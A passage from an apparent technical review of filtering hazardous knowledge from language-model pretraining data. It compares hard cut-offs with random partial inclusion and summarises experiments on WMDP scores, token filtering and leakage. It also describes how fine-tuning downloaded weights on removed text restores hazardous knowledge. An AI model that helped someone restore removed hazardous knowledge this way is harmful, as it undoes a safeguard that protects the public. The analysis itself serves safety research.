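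Under this formula, the developer should always keep part of the set, however large *h* is, because the square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero. This result depends on the choice of curve. If the benefit were *v* ln(1 + *q*) instead, the developer should remove the whole set whenever *h* is at least as large as *v*.

Partial inclusion also doesn't have to be random. The developer could keep the quarter of the chemistry posts with the lowest scores, which would be better than a random quarter if the score ranks those posts correctly. Diminishing returns are therefore mainly an argument against one cut-off for every kind of text. Elisson and Elvers similarly concluded that one size limit doesn't suit every industry. A random draw makes sense when the score can't separate the posts any further, or when the lowest-scoring posts are all alike, for instance all elementary.

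Harm can also level off, as it might for a laboratory method that a model learns from a handful of documents. Suppose harm is *h*√*q* and benefit is *vq*. Keeping a tenth of the documents then gives 10% of the benefit and 32% of the harm, and the best choice is to keep everything if *v* is larger than *h* and nothing otherwise. If harm and benefit both follow the same square-root curve, the best choice is again to keep all or nothing. In this family of curves, partial inclusion is best only when the benefit levels off sooner than the harm, and finding out whether it does requires experiments that vary how many of the documents are kept.

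### When the score misranks a whole group

A different failure occurs when the classifier gives the wrong scores to a whole group of similar documents. The classifier in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* wrongly flagged safety data sheets, among other groups. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 benign documents in band D are safety data sheets. A cut-off at 0.6 removes all of them, while the ramp leaves about 100, which may be enough for a model to learn what such a document contains.

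However, the ramp also keeps 600 harmful documents from the same band. A developer who noticed the problem could exempt safety data sheets from the filter and keep all 1,000 of them, without letting in any other document from band D. Random inclusion therefore gives some protection against mistakes that nobody has found yet, but it lets in many harmful documents.

The ramp does not protect against the opposite mistake. If a group of harmful papers scores below 0.4, perhaps because the classifier has seen little text in that style, the ramp keeps them all, just as a cut-off at 0.4 would. The developer can find them only by auditing the low score bands.

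### Training on a truncated distribution

*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (Ayed and Hayou, 2023) studies how a score cut-off affects a model when the supply of data is unlimited. Data pruning means training on a small part of a dataset to save computing time. The scores measure how useful an example is for training, and the experiments use synthetic data and images, so the evidence is about efficiency, not safety.

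They consider any method that gives each example a score and keeps the fraction *r* with the best scores. As the dataset grows, the kept examples come to look like draws from the original distribution restricted to the region that passes the cut-off. In their convention, lower scores are better, as in a safety filter. Training then minimises

E[ℓ | *g* ≤ *t*],

where ℓ is the loss, *g* is the score and *t* is the cut-off that keeps a fraction *r* of the data. The model gets no information about the rest of the distribution, and collecting more data doesn't help, because the same cut-off removes the same region again.

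Ayed and Hayou judge pruning methods by two standards. A method is *consistent* if the average loss on the kept data approaches the true average loss for every setting of the model's parameters. It is *valid* if the trained model's error approaches the lowest error that any model of its type could reach. Random pruning meets both standards.

Three theorems, which they call "No Free Lunch" results, show where score-based pruning falls short:

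- In classification with two classes, if the available models are flexible enough to approximate any continuous function, no score-based method is consistent for all of them.
- If the score also depends on an example's label, the method isn't even valid for sufficiently large models once *r* is small enough.
- For nearly any type of model and any score, some data distribution exists on which the method fails at small *r*.

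In the proof of the last of these results, most of the data lies around a point that doesn't score highly. A strict cut-off then discards most of it and leaves the model to train on an unrepresentative remainder.

For a language model, the label is the word that follows each context, so a filter that scores whole documents bases its score on labels as well as contexts. The theorem covers only two-class problems, but it suggests that a text filter could distort what a model predicts in a given context, as well as which contexts appear in its training data.

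Their fix is to reserve part of the training set for randomly chosen rejects. Suppose the developer can keep 20% of the data and sets aside a tenth of that for exploration. The best-scoring 18% go in automatically, and the remaining 2% are drawn at random from the other 82%. Each reject has a 2.4% chance of inclusion and, if drawn, gets a weight of 41. This is the Horvitz–Thompson weight again, and it makes the training loss unbiased at any dataset size.

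Ayed and Hayou tested the repair on logistic regression, a model that predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label. They generated a million examples with 20 input variables and pruned them by GraNd score, keeping the examples with the largest effect on the model's parameters. In this test, those were the examples with the most surprising labels. When they kept only 20% of the data, most of the remaining examples had the less likely label for their inputs, so the model learned the reverse of the true pattern. The resulting error didn't disappear with more data.

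With 10% of the budget used for weighted exploration, the error disappeared at every level of pruning. At moderate levels, the repaired method needed a third to a half as much data as random pruning to reach the same error. But when only 10% of the data was kept, random pruning beat both versions of GraNd. On two standard sets of small images, the scoring methods mostly did worse than random pruning once they kept less than about 30% of the data. The repair helped there, and with a well-chosen exploration share it sometimes beat random pruning, though not always by a significant margin. The authors explicitly don't claim that it always will.

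Later work gives the idea some support. In *Data Pruning* (2026), random selection again beat every scoring method at the most extreme pruning levels, which suggests that very small training sets need a mixture of easy and hard examples. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared fine-tuning on only the top-scoring examples with fine-tuning on a set chosen half from the top and half at random. For instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the mixed set did better in three set-ups and the top-scoring examples alone did better in the other two.

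The worst failures all occur when pruning removes most of the data, whereas the cut-off at 0.6 removes only 1.5% of the example corpus. The results may matter more within a single subject. A filter that removes 5% of a corpus could easily remove most of its virology, and the model would then learn about virology from the unusual documents that score low.

The repair is unsuitable for a safety filter, because its weights would restore the influence of the harmful documents that the filter removed. Without the weights, the developer would add back a random sample of the rejected documents, most of them harmful.

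### Why unweighted selection can beat weighted selection

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) shows that unbiased weights can make a model worse, sometimes much worse. This at first seems to contradict the previous paragraph.

In this setup, a developer has many unlabelled examples and can afford to label only some of them. A rough *surrogate model*, trained earlier on a little data, predicts the labels, and the developer uses these predictions to help decide which examples to label. The developer keeps each example with a probability π that can depend on the predictions, then trains on the kept examples, either weighting each by 1/π or leaving them unweighted.

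The weights can make an estimate less precise, as in fitting a straight line. Suppose that *y* = θ*x* plus random noise, and that the developer wants to estimate the slope θ. Points far from *x* = 0 determine the slope much more precisely than points near it, because the same amount of noise tilts the line less. The developer can therefore get a precise estimate without weights by keeping only the points with the largest |*x*|. Weighting by 1/π reduces the influence of the informative points, which were likely to be kept, and increases the influence of the few uninformative points that were kept.

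If *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the developer keeps a tenth of the points, the best unweighted selection has about half the squared error of the best weighted one. The advantage grows when a few points lie far from the rest. In one of Kolossov and colleagues' examples, the advantage exceeds a factor of 30, and they prove it can be arbitrarily large.

The unweighted selection has no bias in this example because the same straight line fits every part of the data, so choosing points by *x* doesn't tilt it. Kolossov and colleagues' main results require that the best parameters for the selected data also be the best for all the data. If they differ, the error generally doesn't shrink to zero however much data there is. In Ayed and Hayou's test, GraNd broke this condition by choosing examples with surprising labels. So the two papers are compatible, and whether to use weights depends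 on whether selection changes which parameters are best.

Their Theorem 4 is more general. It assumes that the developer trains and tests with the same loss, that the model is of the right type for the data, and that some technical conditions hold. Whenever the fraction of data kept is small enough, some biased method then beats the best unbiased one. The proof only slightly alters the 1/π weights, so it doesn't show that dropping them altogether would be better. The paper attributes the restriction to small fractions to its method of proof.

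Kolossov and colleagues also showed that when the developer uses no weights, the best selection is a cut-off, with randomness only among tied examples, as in the Neyman–Pearson argument. But here each example's score depends on which other examples are selected. An example that differs from everything already in the set is worth more than one that resembles it, so the score accounts for diminishing returns.

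Ties can be very common in this theory. In one example, the data fall into separate categories, and the model has to learn a rate for each that is unrelated to the others. Dropping a category would leave its rate unknown, so the best rule keeps some examples from every category, with more from categories where the label is harder to predict. Examples within a category are interchangeable, so they tie, and the developer may as well draw them at random.

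When the surrogate is unreliable, Kolossov and colleagues recommend planning for the most uncertain labels compatible with its predictions. In the same example, suppose the surrogate predicts a rate of 1% in one category and 40% in another of the same size. A developer who trusts it completely does best by keeping about 4.9 times as many examples from the second category. If both true rates could be up to five percentage points higher, the ratio falls to about 2.1. Doubt about the score makes the best inclusion probabilities more even, which is perhaps the clearest theoretical support for a gentle slope over a steep one.

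Their test on real images gave a similar result. They trained a classifier to detect cars in street scenes, using 34,345 images that a separate program had reduced to 2,048 numbers each. They compared a strict cut-off, keeping only the images whose labels the surrogate found hardest to predict, with random selection that favoured such images. When they kept at least about 40% of the images, favouring the hard ones gave a lower error than training on the full set, and the strength of that preference made little difference. Below 30%, the milder random selection did much better than the strict cut-off.

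That doesn't contradict their theorem about cut-offs, which assumes a perfect surrogate, a score that adjusts to the selected set, and far more examples than parameters. The experiment met none of these assumptions. Safety classifiers are also imperfect and score each document separately, so in those respects they are closer to the experiment than to the theorem's assumptions. But the experiment measured car recognition after discarding most of the data, and a safety filter usually discards little.

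### Aiming at something other than the raw data

In both papers, success means low error on the original distribution, but a safety filter is meant to change that distribution. By the papers' standard, removing 15,000 documents at random from the example corpus is harmless, while the cut-off at 0.6 introduces a bias. The random removal is useless for safety, however, because it leaves the dose at 1.8%.

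The developer wants the model to do well on benign documents and, at least for hazardous knowledge, badly on harmful ones. Ayed and Hayou's result is still relevant to the first aim. A cut-off also removes every benign document that scores above it, and no amount of extra data will fill that gap. In the example, a cut-off at 0.6 removes only 0.4% of the benign documents, but these are the ones, such as vaccine research, that most resemble harmful text. The ramp removes more benign documents in total but keeps a tenth of those in band D.

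The developer could in principle correct this by applying 1/π weights only to the benign documents, but that requires knowing which documents are benign, and a developer who knew that would have no reason to remove them.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, come somewhat closer to the safety problem because their training data can differ from the target. In their model, one rule labels the training examples, another gives the correct labels, and a third determines which examples are easy or hard. They assume that data is plentiful, the fraction kept is fixed and the rule for difficulty is excellent. Under these assumptions, keeping the hardest examples is best if the training labels are also excellent, while keeping the easiest is best if the labels are poor.

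They found a similar reversal on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using labels that a model had generated. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the labelling model had trained on only 160,000 images, but keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million.

A follow-up paper, *Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026), proves that when data are very plentiful and the score is well aligned with the true labels, the best training set for one simple kind of classifier contains only the hardest examples. It has twice as many examples as there are input variables, so 40 variables call for 80 examples, however large the original dataset is. When data are scarce and the score is poorly aligned, keeping everything is best.

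These results show that the best cut-off can even switch between keeping high-scoring documents and keeping low-scoring ones, depending on the quality of the data and the score. They provide little evidence about random inclusion, because Dohmatob and colleagues compare cut-offs only with each other and with purely random selection, not with rules that change the probability of inclusion gradually with the score. Their target also differs from the training data in its labels, not its subjects. A theory of safety filtering would have to reward both ignorance of the forget domain and knowledge of the retain domain, and none of these papers attempts that.

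### How many copies of a fact get through

The theories above mostly concern average error over a large dataset, but a developer filtering hazardous knowledge may care more about whether a particular fact remains in the training data. If a fact appears in *k* documents and the developer keeps each one independently with probability π, the number of copies kept follows a binomial distribution with mean *k*π, and the chance that none is kept is (1 − π)^*k*.

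| Documents containing the fact | Average copies left at π = 0.1 | Chance that none is left at π = 0.1 | Chance that none is left at π = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 5 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 200 | 20 | less than one in a billion | 13% |

With an inclusion probability of 0.1, filtering removes every copy of a fact that appears in 20 documents 12% of the time, and almost never does so for a fact in 200 documents. To be 95% sure of removing every copy of the first fact, the developer would need an inclusion probability of about 1 in 400. If the developer redraws the sample at every epoch, the chance that the model never encounters that fact falls from 12% to about 0.02% over four epochs.

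Whether one or two surviving copies matter depends on how many times a fact must appear in training before a model learns it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies and tested them on details such as a person's birthplace. When the biographies made up too small a share of the mixture, the models learned almost none of them. In one run, a small model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still answered almost nothing correctly.

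Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. Storing a fact reduces the training loss only when the fact comes up, so storing a rare fact reduces the loss less than using the same capacity to predict ordinary text. The model therefore doesn't learn facts that appear below a threshold frequency.

In a corpus of fixed size, such a threshold is a minimum number of copies. If that minimum were ten and each document were kept with probability 0.1, a fact in 20 documents would almost never reach it, while a fact in 200 would do so more than 99% of the time. A random filter could therefore prevent a model from learning a rare fact even if some copies of it remain in the corpus.

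Relying on this would be risky, because the threshold falls as models grow. In Gu and colleagues' experiments, it fell slightly faster than model size rose, so a model ten times larger would have a threshold about 14 times lower. An inclusion probability that protects a small model might fail for a larger one trained on the same corpus.

Another of their experiments gives a further reason to avoid 1/π weights in a safety filter. They discarded half of the biographies at random but kept the biographies' total share of the training data the same, so the model saw each remaining one twice as often. Its accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. Giving a few surviving hazardous documents ten times the weight might similarly push their contents over the threshold, and the model could learn facts it would have missed in the unfiltered corpus.

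Documents that describe the same method tend to use similar words and get similar scores, so a cut-off usually keeps or removes them together. In the extreme case, all 20 documents that describe a method have the same score. If that score has a 10% chance of falling below the cut-off, an average of 2 documents survive, the same as with independent draws at π = 0.1. But there is a 90% chance that none survive, compared with 12% for independent draws, and a 10% chance that all 20 do.

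Having similar documents pass or fail together is clearly better for a hazardous fact that a model could learn from a copy or two. It is worse for a benign topic with high scores, because the topic has a 90% chance of being left out of the training data entirely. A developer could get the same effect with probabilistic inclusion by grouping similar documents and making one random draw for each group. Fewer facts would then appear in only a copy or two, but any hazardous group that got through would be included in full.

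## Experiments that move the cut-off for hazardous knowledge

Researchers can't work out from theory how much a model learns from documents near a cut-off, so they have to train models to measure it. Three teams have trained models on data filtered for hazardous knowledge, or for a harmless stand-in, and all three used hard thresholds. None of them trained a model on a random half of its borderline documents. Two other experiments did something similar. In one, researchers scrambled a filter's labels at random, and in the other, OpenAI halved some of its biology data.

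### Training with and without a filter

Chen and colleagues trained their models in pairs, one on unfiltered and one on filtered data. Removing documents shrinks a dataset, which could make a model worse regardless of what the documents contain. The researchers therefore built each filtered dataset from a larger pool, so that both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples.

Chen and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions from WMDP, where guessing among the four answers scores 25%. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% (±0.4 points), and the model filtered at a cut-off of 0.939 scored 30.8% (±0.4 points). They call this a 33% reduction because the score above the guessing rate fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Assuming each model guessed when it didn't know the answer, the unfiltered model knew about 12% of the answers and the filtered model about 8%. Because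 the unfiltered model knew little, the result may not hold for a model that knows most of the answers.

At the same cut-off, they found no significant drop in scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Across the full range of cut-offs, overly aggressive filtering lowered chemistry and biology scores the most. Mathematics scores rose at some cut-offs and fell at others. There is no obvious reason for a weapons filter to have this effect, so the swings give a rough idea of how much scores can vary by chance. They also chose the 0.939 cut-off from several for its good trade-off, so a repeat of the experiment might well give slightly less favourable results.

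O'Brien and colleagues found a larger effect with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each model on 500 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words) of web text, then on 50 billion more from a mixture with extra scientific and instructional text. They made up for the removed documents by training on the filtered data slightly more than once.

They chose the cut-off of 0.0105 based on how much text they were willing to lose, not on what probability of harm would justify removing a document, and deliberately did little further tuning. Many documents were too long for the classifier to score in one piece, so it scored them in chunks. A single chunk above the cut-off was enough to remove the whole document, so long documents had more chances to be removed.

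The team also found that a model can score 46% on WMDP's biology questions just by always picking the longest answer. They dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. A second version of the test hides the options and checks which answer the model rates as most probable.

The table gives the results in percent. "List" means the filter removed every document containing at least two of the team's suspect terms. "List + classifier" means it removed only those that also scored above 0.0105.

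| Filter in main stage | Filter in late stage | Hazard test, options shown | Hazard test, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| List | List | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| List | List + classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| List + classifier | List + classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
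| List + classifier | List | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

The list alone removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage and 9.4% in the late stage. Adding the classifier reduced the late-stage figure to 5.0%.

Every filter lowered scores on the first hazard test by at least six points and reduced scores on the second to about chance. General performance hardly changed. Where the general average rose, most of the gain came from one test, which involves predicting the last word of a passage.

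The differences between the four filters are too small to rank them. The first hazard test has 868 questions, so the standard error of each score is about 1.6 points. The paper also gives the list-only model's score on these questions as 35.4% in one place and 34.7% in another.

### When the better classifier made the worse filter

Chen and colleagues tried four ways of detecting weapons-related text besides the small fine-tuned classifier and the larger prompted model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two compared how well an ordinary model and a model exposed to harmful text predicted a document, on the theory that the document is likely harmful if the exposed model predicts it much better. They fine-tuned the exposed model on harmful documents in one version and put such documents in its prompt in the other. The last two methods were a simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and a search for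 the names of dangerous items.

They ranked the methods by *F1*, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. They left out the name search because they had designed it to catch only some kinds of harm. The prompted model scored highest at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94.

The order reversed in training. Using the prompted model as a second check slightly raised weapons knowledge, as mentioned earlier, while adding the name search as an alternative way to flag a document made no consistent difference.

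Apart from the mismatch between generated and real documents, Chen and colleagues suspect that harm is hard to define in a prompt, whereas fine-tuning lets a classifier learn from labelled examples. Another possible reason is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the test documents, so the ranking partly measured how well a model could classify its own writing, which may be unusually easy.

The second classifier can only restore documents that the first has flagged. At any given cut-off for the first classifier, the combined filter therefore removes fewer documents than the first classifier would alone, including fewer harmful ones. This would explain a smaller reduction in hazardous knowledge, but not an increase. The increase may just be random variation between two training runs when the filter has removed little hazardous material.

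Another experiment suggests that the fault lay in the test documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge because their models were too small to show measurable dangerous abilities. Medicine was the forget domain, and biology was the closest part of the retain domain. They built a series of increasingly accurate classifiers, set each one to remove exactly 20% of the training tokens, and trained models on the rest. The more accurate classifiers did make better filters. They had measured accuracy on text from the same web collection that they used for training, which may be why accuracy predicted how well the classifiers filtered.

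Fixing the amount of text removed also makes the comparison fairer. Two classifiers with the same cut-off can remove very different amounts, so a difference between the trained models could come from the quantity removed or from the quality of the scores.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Rathi and Radford mainly propose filtering individual tokens. Their classifier scores each token using the text on both sides of it, so it can distinguish a computer virus from a biological one. They tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. With *masking*, the token stays in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict it. With *removal*, the model isn't trained to predict the token either, and a placeholder replaces it in the input.

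To compare token filtering with document filtering, they trained models of 521 million parameters at a range of cut-offs, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured how well each model predicted medical and biological papers. When both methods worsened prediction of medical papers by the same amount, token filtering worsened prediction of biological papers less.

Medical tokens were spread across most of the documents, which explains the advantage. Only about 23% of documents contained none, so a document filter could remove all medical content only by discarding most of the corpus. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those were medical, so removing them also discarded a similar amount of benign text.

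Rathi and Radford measure the size of the effect as a *compute slowdown*. They estimate how much less computing power an unfiltered model would need to reach a filtered model's error on medical text. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

These slowdowns can be converted to model sizes. The training set-up increases text in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with roughly the square of model size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore means that the filtered 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to an unfiltered model with about 22 million. The smallest model in the series had 61 million, so the larger figure seems to rely on extending the curve below the sizes tested.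 Teaching a filtered model medicine afterwards takes much less compute than either figure suggests.

The slowdown increased with model size for both kinds of filter. The filtered models still got better at predicting medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones.

The largest filtered models scored close to guessing on two medical exams. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, several of the filtered models gave answers about the temperatures at which each occurs. The largest models showed no noticeable loss on the general retain-domain tests, but token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, which is closely related to the forget domain.

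Developers would usually also want a filtered model to refuse questions about the forget domain rather than answer them badly. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse consumer health questions while answering ordinary requests. The token-removal model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The document-filtering model refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

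The researchers think token removal helps because the model only has to distinguish text like its training data from text unlike it. This wouldn't work for toxicity, since the words in an insult also occur in harmless text. However, small models trained with token filtering were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to allow one subject and refuse the other.

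A document filter leaves medical terms scattered through the documents it keeps, which may make familiar and unfamiliar text harder to distinguish. If so, keeping a random share of hazardous documents might have the same effect and make refusal training harder, though these experiments didn't test that.

### Aggressive cut-offs and larger models

A developer with a poor classifier can still catch nearly all of the harmful text by setting a very low cut-off and accepting the loss of a lot of benign text. Rathi and Radford argue that this becomes more attractive as models grow. An aggressive filter removes almost all of the forget domain and much, but not all, of the retain domain. A large enough model can learn the retain domain from the text that remains, but has almost no text from which to learn the forget domain.

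Their experiments support this up to a point. With token masking and models of up to 521 million parameters, stricter cut-offs gave a better trade-off between medical and non-medical prediction as the models got larger. But stricter cut-offs also made the models worse at everything, including the retain domain. The test used their best classifier with its cut-off lowered, so it shows the effect of aggressive filtering when the scores are good. A poor classifier would rank many medical tokens below harmless ones, and the developer would have to remove even more text to catch them.

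The strategy also depends on having plenty of text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose to remove too much rather than too little, and could make up for the loss by adding other scientific text or reusing documents. A developer filtering a small, specialised collection may have no replacements.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter. If that happened, both rules would become less effective, especially the one that deliberately lets some harmful documents through.

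### Relearning from the removed text

Anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it further on the missing subject. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the research papers behind WMDP's biology questions, for about 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. Afterwards, the filtered models still had less knowledge of the subject than the unfiltered one. Previous safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the hazardous knowledge to the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the other safeguards.

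The team adds that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. Someone equipped to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. The team expects good data to be harder to get than compute, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Filtering also gives no protection when a user supplies the information. The filtered models did well on hazardous questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

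In Rathi and Radford's tests, document filtering had a much smaller advantage. They fine-tuned their largest models on medical text until each predicted it as well as the unfiltered model did. The document-filtered model needed about 1.5 times as many tokens as a model that had learned medicine and then gone through *unlearning*, a procedure meant to erase a subject after training. The model with medical tokens removed needed 13 times as many. The two studies used different subjects, safeguards and measures, so they don't directly conflict. Medical terms turn up in most web documents, while specialised virology does not, and document filtering may work better on a subject confined to its own documents.

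One of O'Brien and colleagues' additional tests bears more directly on the effect of leaked documents. They took about 80,000 of the highest-scoring documents the filter had removed from the late-stage data and trained the filtered model on them twice. This raised the model's hazard scores less than training on the same amount of text from the research papers did, especially when the test hid the answer options. Apparently, even documents that score very high can contain little of the knowledge the test measures.

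That is mildly reassuring for probabilistic inclusion, which would let some such documents through. But 80,000 documents is less than 2% of what the filter removed from the late-stage data, and the team expects that the gap would shrink if an attacker had everything the filter removed. The test also measured average scores over hundreds of questions, so it can't rule out that one document revealed one dangerous method.

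### What adjacent cut-offs show about borderline documents

A threshold sweep measures the effect of borderline documents by comparing models trained with and without them. In the example corpus, a cut-off at 0.4 removes band C and a cut-off at 0.6 keeps it, so the difference between the two models shows what band C as a whole adds to hazardous and useful knowledge. Labels can't show this, because a model may learn nothing from a document that looks harmful, or pick up a missing step from one that looks harmless.

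O'Brien and colleagues' results include something close to such a comparison. Using the word list alone is equivalent to using the list and the classifier with a cut-off of 0, because both remove every document the list flags. Raising the late-stage cut-off from 0 to 0.0105 restores the flagged documents with very low classifier scores, which make up about 4.4% of the late-stage data, or almost four million documents. The team also used such documents to replace those the classifier removed.

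The table has two pairs of models that differ in this way. In both, putting the documents back raised general knowledge by 0.7 to 1.6 points. One hazard score fell slightly and the other rose slightly. These documents therefore seem worth keeping, although each setting had only one training run.

The documents that score between 0.0105 and 0.5 would be more interesting. O'Brien and colleagues trained and released a model with the cut-off at 0.5, which removed only 0.9% of main-stage documents, but their benchmark results don't include that model. Its scores would help show whether the much stricter cut-off was necessary.

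Even a complete sweep wouldn't show what happens when a developer keeps half of a band. Suppose a model scores 31% on a hazard test with band C removed and 34% with all of it included. Those results are compatible with three different scores for a model trained on a random half of the band. The score would be 32.5% if the model learns in proportion to the number of documents, as the Neyman–Pearson argument assumes, and 33.1% if learning follows the square-root curve from the previous section. It could stay at 31% if the model needs some minimum number of copies before it learns anything.

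A developer could settle this by training a third model on a random half of the band, but would need to measure precisely, because the first two predictions differ by 0.6 points and Chen and colleagues' scores each have a margin of 0.4. The developer would also have to repeat both the random draw and the training run, because each draw selects different documents.

The sweep measures what band C adds when bands D and E are absent, but the ramp keeps some of band D. If documents in bands C and D describe the same methods, band C may add less once part of band D is in the training data, so the effects of the bands can't simply be added together.

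### Flipping labels at random

In one experiment, Rathi and Radford tested how much classifier mistakes matter by flipping the decisions of their best token classifier with a fixed probability *r*, so that some hazardous material survived at random. A token marked as medical stayed in training with probability *r*, and one marked as non-medical was removed with the same probability. They trained models of up to 521 million parameters at each value of *r*.

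For the medical tokens, this works like probabilistic inclusion with π = *r*. The classifier already disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, so the total error rate is

1 − 0.89(1 − *r*) − 0.11*r*.

The two products correspond to the two ways the final decision can be right. Either the classifier was right and no flip occurred, or it was wrong and a flip corrected it. The table shows the effect in a made-up corpus where the classifier marks 20% of tokens as medical.

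| Flip probability *r* | Total error rate | Marked tokens as a share of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 15% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 2.7% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 5.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 20% |

At *r* = 0.5 the filter does nothing except discard half of the text at random.

The first small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective, and further rises had less and less effect. Rathi and Radford describe the relationship between the error rate and the compute slowdown as a power law, in which each doubling of the error rate divides the slowdown by the same factor. If one doubling cut a slowdown from 100 to 25, for example, the next would cut it to about 6.

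This suggests that harm levels off as the amount of hazardous text grows, as in the square-root example, which makes it harder to justify keeping a random share of that text.

The random loss of non-medical tokens probably doesn't explain the result. Training on less text should make a model slightly worse at everything, including medicine, which would make the filter look more effective. The result must come mainly from the medical tokens that stayed in.

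Part of the steepness, however, comes from measuring the results in compute. A model's prediction error falls slowly as compute increases, so a small difference in error corresponds to a large difference in compute. The same results would look less dramatic as differences in prediction error on medical text.

The experiment also lets through different material from the ramp. Flipping gives every marked token the same chance of survival, however obviously medical it is, while the ramp keeps nothing from the top band and only a tenth of band D. This difference could matter, because the filter worked well with its original 11% error rate and much worse after a little random error was added. A classifier's own mistakes probably fall mostly on ambiguous tokens. If so, leaks near the cut-off do less harm than the same number spread over all the scores, and the experiment makes the ramp look worse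 than it is.

Keeping a random share of tokens also differs from keeping a random share of documents. With *r* = 0.05, one marked token in twenty survives, scattered across nearly every medical passage in the corpus. If each document instead had a 5% chance of being kept, one in twenty would survive whole, and the model would train on complete explanations of fewer topics. An average over all medical text can't show which of these is more dangerous.

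In another test in the same paper, Rathi and Radford kept whole passages by delaying the start of filtering, so that the model trained on everything at first. Starting 40% of the way through training, when the model had already trained on roughly 40% of the medical text, made the filter about ten times less effective, as measured by the slowdown. This is consistent with a model learning much of the hazardous knowledge from only part of the hazardous text, although text from early in training may not have the same effect as text spread throughout. Experiments that directly vary the amount of unsafe text are a better test of how learning depends on that amount.

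### Keeping half of the biology data

OpenAI has tried something close to an inclusion probability of one half on gpt-oss, a large model whose parameters anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to remove harmful content, especially hazardous biology, from the pretraining data. OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half.

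To test whether the filtering had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, another OpenAI model trained without the same filtering. They trained o4-mini not to refuse dangerous questions, using the same data as for gpt-oss, so that refusals wouldn't distort the comparison. The two models performed about equally well on general science and mathematics, so the team expected o4-mini to do better in biology. However, the biology results for gpt-oss were in line with its general ability, and the team concludes that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

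Casper, O'Brien and their colleagues cite this attempt as a case where filtering failed against hazardous knowledge, but it is weak evidence against a hard threshold. The comparison tests the effect of halving the data, while Chen, O'Brien and Rathi's teams all tried to remove as much of the forget domain as their cut-offs allowed. If learning follows anything like the curve in the label-flipping experiment, keeping half of the material should preserve most of what a model learns from it. On the square-root curve, half of the documents cause 71% of the harm.

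The comparison is also less controlled than the others, because OpenAI didn't train two versions of gpt-oss that differed only in their biology data. Other differences between gpt-oss and o4-mini could have hidden a modest effect. OpenAI also applied the reduction to whole datasets rather than scoring each document, so it presumably removed basic biology along with more specialised material, and left plenty of both.

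Wallace and colleagues see a possible advantage in this result: if halving the data made little difference, an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That may be true of text like the half that OpenAI kept, but it is less convincing for hazardous documents that the other filters removed completely, because the model has had no chance to learn their contents.

The ramp likewise includes each document in band C with probability 0.5. These results suggest that a model would still learn most of the hazardous knowledge in that band if many documents repeat it. The same should be true of widely repeated benign knowledge, so halving a band may have little effect on the model's danger or usefulness. Random selection matters more for knowledge that appears in only one or two documents, but losing it would hardly change average benchmark scores.

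## Experiments that vary the share of unsafe data

If a developer keeps every harmless document and keeps each unsafe one with probability π, the dose falls by a factor of roughly π. To be exact, a starting dose of *p* becomes

π*p* / (1 − *p* + π*p*).

At π = 0.5, a dose of 1.2% becomes 0.6%, and a dose of 9.6% becomes 5.0%. Experiments that train models at several doses therefore give a rough idea of what a random filter would do, even when they don't select documents at random. But a ramp sets π from the score, so the unsafe documents it keeps are mostly the low-scoring ones, while most of these experiments add or remove all kinds of unsafe material together. None of them compares a cut-off with a ramp at the same dose.

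### Seven training sets for an image model

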